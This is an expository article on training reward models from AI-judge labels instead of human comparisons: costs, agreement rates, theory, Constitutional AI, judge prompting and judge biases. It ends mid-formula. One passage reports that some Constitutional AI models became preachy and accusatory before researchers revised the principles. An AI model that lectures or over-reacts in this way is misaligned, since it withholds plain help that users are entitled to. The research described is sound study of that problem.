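# Training reward models on AI feedback instead of human preference data: methods, guarantees and failure conditions

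## What a reward model is and why human comparisons are expensive

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. To build one, developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually collect a large set of human judgements about which of two answers is better. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

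Human judgements are slow and costly to collect, so developers increasingly have a second language model make the comparisons. This variant is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The steps after labelling can stay the same, so we first look at what the labels do in ordinary RLHF and why it needs so many of them.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy* because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

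Developers use human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can, as Lambert points out, tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Developers therefore sample two answers to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. The prompt with its two answers is a *preference pair*, and the annotator's verdict is a *human label*. If a language model gives the verdict instead, that model is the *judge* and its verdict is an *AI label*.

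*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the caution or the fuller sentence. The preferred answer is also not necessarily correct, since both answers in a pair can be wrong.

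To turn verdicts into scores, researchers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

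The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes none of these probabilities. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

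Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the verdicts in the data come out as probable as possible. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise this loss over n preference pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the push is 2.7 times as strong when the winner is 1 point below as when it is 1 point above.

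In the last step developers could simply train the policy to earn the highest average reward. But the reward model is only an estimate, and unrestricted optimisation tends to find the answers that it scores too highly. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the instruction-following model they started from. They maximise

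average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number τ sets the size of the charge. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. With τ = 1, an answer whose reward is 1 point higher than another's gains a factor of 2.7 on it. With τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so in practice developers approach the solution gradually. They use a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation, which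 samples answers, scores them and changes the policy a little at a time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus τ log Z(x), and that second term is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the term cancels. The probability of a verdict then depends only on the policy and the reference model, and developers can fit the policy straight to the preference pairs by minimising the average of

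−log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

with β in the place of τ. This removes a model and a good deal of sampling from the process. It removes none of the labels, and it still rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that a human preference costs about $1 to more than $10, while an AI label from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, costs less than one cent.

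Most researchers who publish their own figures report costs near the bottom of that human range or below it. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compares what a fixed budget buys from each source, estimates $1.30 per human pair. This is the low end of a range of roughly $1.30 to $1.55, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 samples by one count and 45,000 by another. The estimate covers only the annotators' pay. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, earned $16 an hour and spent about three minutes on each comparison, or 80 cents of labour per label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, reports paying between 10 and 70 cents a pair.

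Much of the spread comes from how long people take. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), annotators took just under a minute to give only a verdict, and five and a half to six minutes when they also explained their reasoning aloud.

Banerjee and colleagues paid 1.02 cents per AI-judged pair for conversations that called for a helpful reply and 1.94 cents for summaries. Those prices include generating the answers and collecting 32 separate votes on every pair from the judge, Qwen-3-32B, a mid-sized open model. For the helpfulness data, writing the conversations cost $16 and judging them cost $1,053, so a single vote cost about 0.03 cents.

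A stronger judge can cancel most of the saving from AI labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that marking sentiment in reviews with GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial frontier model, would cost 36 cents per example, assuming 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost a quarter of a cent at most. Crowdworkers on the same job cost £0.41 per example, with three people labelling each one. Comparing answers is a different task, and 10,000 tokens is generous for comparing two short ones, but the claim that AI labels cost a hundredth as much as human ones clearly assumes a cheap judge.

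At these prices, labeling 100,000 preference pairs once each costs the following amounts. The two AI rows at the bottom differ mainly in the judge.

| Labels from | Price per pair | Bill for 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People, Lambert | $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| People, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $130,000 |
| People, *HREF* | $0.80 | $80,000 |
| People, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–$0.70 | $10,000–$70,000 |
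| AI, Lambert | under $0.01 | under $1,000 |
| AI, Banerjee and colleagues, answers included | $0.0102–$0.0194 | $1,020–$1,940 |
| AI, GPT-5.2 Pro, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | $0.36 | $36,000 |

The human rows assume annotators without special training. As language models get better at law, medicine or physics, fewer people can tell which of two answers is right, and those people charge more. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Rates also vary widely between buyers. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, listed advertised pay in law, medicine and finance from $24 an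 hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

At three minutes a comparison, 100,000 pairs take 5,000 hours. The labour costs $120,000 at the lowest of those rates and $2 million at the highest, and a lawyer comparing two long contract analyses will need much longer than three minutes. Clients also pay the intermediary's share. Mercor, a large supplier of expert annotators, passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so clients pay roughly one and a half times what the experts earn. The two-thirds figure comes from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese article relaying The Information's account of a financial document. According to the same document, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% in a year, with 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor's experts also evaluate models in other ways,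 so not all of that revenue comes from comparisons. Still, the developers with the best access to AI judges are buying more human judgement than before.

### Contracts, delays and stale comparisons

Buying the labels takes time as well as money. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000 and delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. At the textbook's prices, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, but not all of them end up in training. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks finding out which instructions the annotators misread, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Teams without a working training pipeline may not get that far, and then have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models they no longer trust. Lambert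 thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

Getting a contract can be hard because vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour big or famous customers. Buyers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Labelling speed limits even teams with their own annotators. Fewer than 20 people labelled for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that lasted about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, so 100,000 pairs would take them between 33 and 50 weeks.

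Delay matters because comparisons go out of date. Practitioners want preference data that is *on-policy*, meaning that the answers in it come from the model in training or a closely related one. As training changes the model's answers, the old labels cover answers it no longer gives. Developers therefore collect data in rounds, and Lambert notes that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. There is little evidence on how much fresh data helps, and Lambert calls the need for it poorly documented. If fresh data is needed, developers must pay for 100,000 pairs more than once. An AI judge can label each new batch in the time the computation takes.

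### Why so many labels

Human comparisons are expensive partly because people disagree. Two people judging the same preference pair agree about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs for each task and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summary pairs. Banerjee and colleagues also cite 63% agreement for Anthropic's widely used helpfulness data from 2022. *Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, reports average agreement of 67.4% across five languages, from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian, with 100 prompts in each. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs.

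Percentages like these overstate how reliably annotators agree, since half the agreement could come from chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is 0.27 in MultiPref (10,000 human-labelled pairs) and 0.39 in HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs).

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in such a small sample. In the other 46 comparisons, they repeated it 34 times.

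The measured agreement rates are what Bradley–Terry predicts if the two answers in a typical pair differ by 1 to 2 points of reward. Two people who each independently prefer answer A with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 61% for a reward gap of 1 and 79% for a gap of 2. At those gaps, a single label picks out the better answer 73% to 88% of the time. Developers can get more reliable labels by asking several people. If each person is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, at three times the cost.

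The standard model treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward. This is partly a convenience, because it leaves out differences in annotators' expertise and values. Some methods in Liu and colleagues' survey multiply the reward gap by a reliability factor for each annotator, and others fit a separate reward function for each person or group. When people want different things, more labels give a better estimate of some average of their wishes, but someone still has to decide whether that average is the right target. The three-day experiment suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement is inconsistency, but its ten participants are too few to establish how much.

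Each label also carries little information, since a choice between two answers gives at most one bit and noise sharply reduces that. If two answers differ by 1 point of reward and nobody knows beforehand which is better, one label gives only about 0.16 bits of information about which one is. Annotators are often asked to rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training. Some pairs are more informative than others, so choosing pairs well can reduce the number of labels needed.

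### How the error shrinks, and where it does not

Against these fractions of a bit stands a model with a great many parameters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how many labels the simplest case requires. They assume that a fixed list of d numbers, the *features*, describes each answer to a prompt, that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that the labels follow Bradley–Terry. In a language model the features can be the values in the last internal layer, of which there are 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Fitting the reward model then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

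error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of labels and C depends on how large rewards can get. The error here is the typical mistake (the root mean square) in the predicted reward gap, taken over the preference pairs in the dataset.

With 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.64 for 10,000 labels, 0.20 for 100,000 and 0.10 for 400,000. The constant C is unknown in practice, so only the ratios between these values mean much. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Going from 100,000 to 400,000 costs another $390,000 at $1.30 a pair, or about $3,000 at 1.02 cents a pair. A better way of fitting the same data would not help much, because a matching lower bound shows that the rate is the best possible. The formula is only a rough guide for real reward models, because developers usually train all the layers, which changes the features themselves.

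The more important limit is that the bound applies only over the preference pairs in the dataset. If no pair compares an answer that has an invented citation with one that does not, the data leave the weight on invented citations undetermined, and the bound does not cover that weight, however large n grows. Developers use the reward model to search for the highest-scoring answers, and an answer of a kind that is rare in the data can score highest through estimation error alone. The gap would do little harm if they only scored answers like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible answers in which a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of labels above one.

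Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each policy's estimated reward before choosing among policies. The penalty grows with the distance between the policy's answers and the data. The pessimistic policy's shortfall does shrink, at the rate √(d/n) multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the *best* answers. Poor coverage of bad answers does no harm, because the penalty steers the policy away from them. Up to a constant, no method can do better on problems of this kind. The exact calculation is impractical for neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues argue that keeping the policy close to the original model has a similar effect, which gives the KL penalty a theoretical rationale. The importance of coverage also helps explain why fresh comparisons are needed, since a policy that has changed during training may give answers that the old pairs do not cover.

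None of these results requires the labeller to be human. If a judge's verdicts also follow Bradley–Terry, the same theorem applies, but the fitted reward model converges on the judge's preferences instead of people's. The same money also buys perhaps a hundred times as many labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preferences are "low-noise and high-bias". Whether a particular judge can replace human labellers depends first on how often its verdicts differ from a person's, given that two people already disagree on 20–40% of pairs. It also depends on whether those differences are random or systematic. More labels average out random differences, but the reward model will learn systematic ones, such as a preference for longer answers.

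## How to get preference labels from a language model

The AI label depends on how the question to the judge is worded, which answer comes first and how the verdict is read. These choices therefore also affect the *agreement rate*, the share of preference pairs on which the AI label matches the human one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues document their labelling procedure well in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They used PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, to label pairs for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully and replying harmlessly.

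### One label, step by step

Developers first collect prompts, which should resemble what users will later ask. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including questions with false premises and tasks with reference answers. To train a model that responds well to harmful requests, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke bad replies and 140,335 more that a language model wrote.

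The next step is to generate candidate answers. Bai and colleagues sampled both answers from the model they were about to train, so the pairs were on-policy, at least early in training. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which included several sizes of the same model family. If polished prose came only from strong models, a reward model could learn to reward polish instead of quality. Including models from the same family reduces this risk because they write in a similar style but differ in quality. The drawback of a pool is that its answers may not be on-policy.

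The judge's prompt starts with instructions, which may be a single line or several paragraphs defining coherence, accuracy and coverage, like the guidelines for human annotators. Worked examples can follow, then the pair itself. The text stops at a phrase such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token is the verdict. Lee and colleagues do not have the judge write that token. They look up the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2", rescale them to add up to one, then swap the answers and ask again. For a pair of answers A and B, the numbers might be:

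| Order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Rescaled probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 |
| B shown first | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50 |

The label is the average of the two probabilities, 0.65 for A. A single query would have given 0.80 or 0.50, depending on which answer came first. Averaging is a reasonable correction. If coming first adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the judge's probability for A without that effect would be 0.67, close to 0.65.

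The effect of position can be large. Lee and colleagues showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, which meant it had changed its preferred summary. The largest PaLM 2 model did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When this happened, the largest model usually favoured the first position, while the other two favoured the second. Averaging the results from both orders moves the labels for these pairs towards 0.5.

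If the judge gives one answer a 0.65 probability of being better, developers can train on 0.65 directly, as a *soft label*, or round it to 1, a *hard label*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a soft label of 0.65 corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. No finite gap gives a probability of 1, so training on a hard label keeps pushing the two scores apart, even if the judge's probability was close to 0.5. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They attribute this to calibration, because the judge's probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well on their test questions.

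### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "RL from AI feedback". To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness, they replaced those labels with 16 written principles, the "constitution". The method has two stages, and a language model provides preference labels only in the second.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and names an app that can do it. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it answers that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. After another instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The researchers ran four such rounds on each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions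 from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, so that reinforcement learning started from a model that already produced roughly the right kind of answer.

Large models produced nearly as harmless a revision when asked to rewrite a response directly, without critiquing it first. Many critiques were also inaccurate or overstated, but the researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

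In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 prompts. A separate pretrained model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one of the principles, again drawn at random. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" became the soft label. For helpfulness, the researchers used 135,296 human comparisons, and they trained a single reward model on both sets. They note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but wanted to show what AI labels could do alone. The method still relied on people to write the principles, the examples and many of the prompts, and to label every helpfulness pair.

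Written principles are easy to change, whereas changing the guidelines for human annotators means paying them to label again. In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", some of the trained models became preachy and accusatory, so the researchers rewrote principles to disfavour over-reactive answers, which seemed to help. Drawing a principle at random for each pair of answers also made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout, although the researchers judged this by inspection and did not measure it.

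"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested having the judge reason in writing before choosing. The judge had usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities were near 0 or 1 and no longer calibrated. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Clamping to between 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the tighter range helped more. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. A label of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, so a clamped label records which answer won but almost nothing about the margin.

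### From ratings to rubrics

Constitutional AI asks a model one question about each pair of answers, whereas UltraFeedback asks for ratings. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, read a prompt with four answers and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instructions described what each score meant and required a written reason. The 255,864 rated answers produced 340,025 preference pairs, several times as many as most human-labelled datasets of the time contained.

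UltraFeedback averages the four scores for each answer, which is a value judgement because it gives every criterion equal weight. An answer that scores 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 3 for honesty and 1 for truthfulness averages 3.5. It therefore beats an answer that scores 4 for truthfulness and 3 for everything else, which averages 3.25. A developer who wants truthfulness to count for more has to change the weights.

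Cui and colleagues compared these ratings with a single overall score for each answer. They trained a reward model on each kind of score, mixed with the same human data, and tested how often it picked the answer people had preferred. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons absent from the training data, the model trained on separate criteria was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. On three other sets the difference was at most one percentage point. The gain may not come from the separate criteria, because GPT-4 rated the four answers side by side for the criteria but one at a time for the overall score.

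GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The test used 400 pairs and allowed ties, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 matched a single annotator 59.7% of the time, while two annotators matched each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time.

Criteria such as "helpfulness" apply to every prompt. In late 2024, developers began writing separate criteria for each prompt, according to *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF textbook. In one example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The list of criteria, or *rubric*, has hard rules requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles such as clarity and consistent style. A judge can check that there are five artefacts far more reliably than it can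 decide which of two lists is better.

Usually a language model writes the rubric too. In one of the prompts that Lambert reproduces, the model receives a science question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, or −1 or −2 if it describes a common mistake. To get a preference label, a developer can score both answers and compare the totals, but many now use the score directly as the reward. Lambert reports meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality. Writing a rubric for every prompt adds to the cost, and anything the rubric omits does not affect the score.

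Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" straight after the question has also become less common. According to Lambert, judges now usually explain their reasoning before choosing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that combine the two methods, writing text but still using the probability of the answer token as the score. Several groups have trained models specifically for judging, such as Prometheus and Auto-J, but Lambert finds few documented training recipes that use them. Leading general models already get extensive training in judging, so Lambert considers a custom judge worthwhile mainly when the work depends on private information.

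### Which instructions help

Lee and colleagues tested prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each task. These are agreement rates for the largest PaLM 2 model:

| Judge's prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
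| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

With samples of this size, each rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The differences between prompts are somewhat more precise because every prompt was tested on the same pairs, but many are still too small to interpret. Reasoning helped on all three tasks when the instructions were short. Detailed instructions helped only with summaries, perhaps because a good summary has to meet more requirements. No prompt was best for every task, so developers need some human labels to choose one. The choice can also affect the trained policy. In Lee and colleagues' one test of this, the policy trained on the 78.0% labels beat the one trained on the 76.1% labels.

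The choice of judge made a much larger difference. With the best summary prompt, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human annotators on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Human annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset. However, the largest model probably had an easier test than they did, because the researchers kept only summary pairs on which the annotator had been confident.

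Reasoning also has the best record in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in five judges. The comparison uses 400 pairs from MT-Bench, which contains ordinary chatbot answers with human verdicts, and about 200 from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing in ways meant to mislead the judge. Each cell gives the percentage agreement on MT-Bench, then on LLMBar. The rubric here is a general list of five criteria.

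| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
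| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Reasoning did not lower agreement for any judge on either set, and it raised Claude's by 13 points on LLMBar. Most of the other gains from reasoning were small. Combining all three measures gave the best results on MT-Bench for Claude, Llama and Flash, but lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points. Flash reached the highest agreement on MT-Bench at only about a tenth of a cent per pair. A developer on a budget may gain more from a better prompt than from a more expensive judge, even though size made a large difference within the PaLM 2 family. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers probably do not apply to current models.

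### Why order swapping hurt some judges

On LLMBar, asking in both orders lowered agreement for every judge, by 11 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama. Most of this drop comes from how Soumik combined the two verdicts, so it is weak evidence against swapping. The judges replied "A", "B" or "tie", and Soumik recorded a tie if the replies in the two orders disagreed. Because LLMBar has no true ties, a pair counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, so the rule could hardly raise agreement. On MT-Bench, where people do call ties, the same rule gave small gains.

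Lee and colleagues' averaging does not discard verdicts in this way. If a judge gives the better answer 0.90 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the average is 0.60 and the label still favors the better answer. A tie is also less harmful in training data than in a test, because the developer can drop the pair and lose only a fraction of a cent, whereas a wrong label would train the reward model on an error. But dropping pairs removes close and difficult comparisons more often than easy ones.

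Swapping the order of the answers may also matter less than it used to. When Soumik showed the five judges two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. When the answers differ, judges can still change their verdict with the order. Claude's changed verdicts produced ties on 33% of MT-Bench pairs, but on 12.5% once its prompt also included a rubric and asked for reasoning.

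### Worked examples can tilt the verdict

Lee and colleagues put examples in the prompt to show the judge what the developer wants, but found that they helped only with harmlessness. For summaries, adding eight examples to a prompt with detailed instructions reduced agreement with human preferences from 77.4% to 69.8%. They suspected that they had chosen poor examples, so they tested a different prompt ten times, each with one randomly chosen example. The best result only matched the 76.1% they got with that prompt and no examples.

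The balance of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt may skew its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which had to accept or reject single answers to questions about videos. Only the four examples in the prompt changed between tests. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers in one dataset. With two accepted and two rejected examples, the judge accepted about 55%. With three accepted and one rejected, it accepted 86%, and made 66 false acceptances against 7 false rejections. One accepted and three rejected examples had almost no effect, and the judge accepted 58%. The pattern was the same in a second dataset, where the mostly accepted examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to about 20 points above the human rate.

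Ahmad and colleagues think the judge was already biased towards accepting, so examples of rejection had to overcome this bias before they could lower the acceptance rate. They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Comparisons of two answers have no "accept" option, and the nearest equivalent would be a set of examples in which "1" is usually correct. Averaging over both orders should cancel much of the resulting bias, but it would not cancel a bias towards a kind of answer, for instance if the longer answer won in every example. Balancing the examples takes no extra effort, and Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt did this by including one example where "1" was correct and one where "2" was.

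### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

Position bias is the easiest to remove because developers can swap the order of the answers, but swapping doesn't remove formatting bias. Soumik gave the judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Swapping the order barely changed this preference. Reasoning reduced it, but most of it remained for Claude and Gemini Pro.

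One way to stop a language model from favoring an answer for its presentation is to instruct it to ignore presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this by adding source titles and similar citation markers to an answer without changing its substance. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%, although the correct verdict was always a tie. Strict instructions to disregard citations removed the preference.

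Prompts that told the judges to put correctness first also made them miss real differences. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step of the argument. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer essentially every time. An instruction to put correctness first reduced this to 71.5% for Claude and 79% for DeepSeek, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest prompt, which demanded a tie unless the substance differed, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer in only 2% of comparisons. The judges still identified the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong, so they had not lost their general ability. They seem to have treated the missing step as a matter of presentation.

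The strictest prompt was a stress test, and few developers would use it. Milder wording reduced the judges' accuracy much less. On 50 further pairs about financial questions, the three judges chose the better answer at least 88% of the time under the two mildest instructions. Zhao and colleagues also tried splitting the job into two calls. The first rewrites each answer as a record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and anything missing, with the citations removed, and the second compares the records. The first call does part of the judging, since it notes missing steps. With this method, the three judges returned to 97–100% accuracy, at five to six times the price of a single call, or about 2 cents a pair with GPT-5.5. A developer who adds an instruction against some bias should test it on pairs with a known difference in quality, as well as on pairs that deserve a tie.

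### Several verdicts on one pair

Developers can also combine several verdicts from the same judge, but the results are mixed. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement by averaging over five written chains of reasoning. Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 and found that agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop when they sampled most randomly. They had to let the judge choose less likely words to vary its reasoning, which may have made each chain worse. In one example, about kittens with a parasite, the judge's more random reasoning credited one summary with a detail that appeared only in the other.

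Using different models avoids that problem, but a majority vote cancels fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, made by different companies, judge 266 pairs of answers, each pitting one of the researchers' own models against another model. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, people gave the researchers' models 78.5% of wins, compared with 83.9% from GPT-4 and 95.1% from Claude. On UltraChat, people gave them 46.3%, GPT-4 61.0% and Claude 73.5%. On Evol-Instruct, both judges gave them fewer wins than people did, with 57.1% from GPT-4 and 59.6% from Claude against 68.1% from people. With at most 100 pairs per benchmark, the smaller gaps could be chance, but the two judges erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks, so averaging them would not have cancelled the error. In Soumik's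 formatting test, a majority vote of the five judges would likewise still favour markdown far more often than people do.

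## Training on AI labels, and how the results compare with human labels

A developer with a working judge can use it in three ways. The usual way is to train a reward model on the judge's labels. The developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The third option is to train the judge itself on preference pairs, which turns it into a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The options differ in how often the judge has to run and in how reliable the rewards remain as the policy's answers change.

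### Fitting a reward model to the judge

The loss for human labels needs only a winner and a loser. For soft labels, Lee and colleagues used the cross-entropy instead. If q is the judge's probability that answer A is better, and p = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) is the reward model's, then

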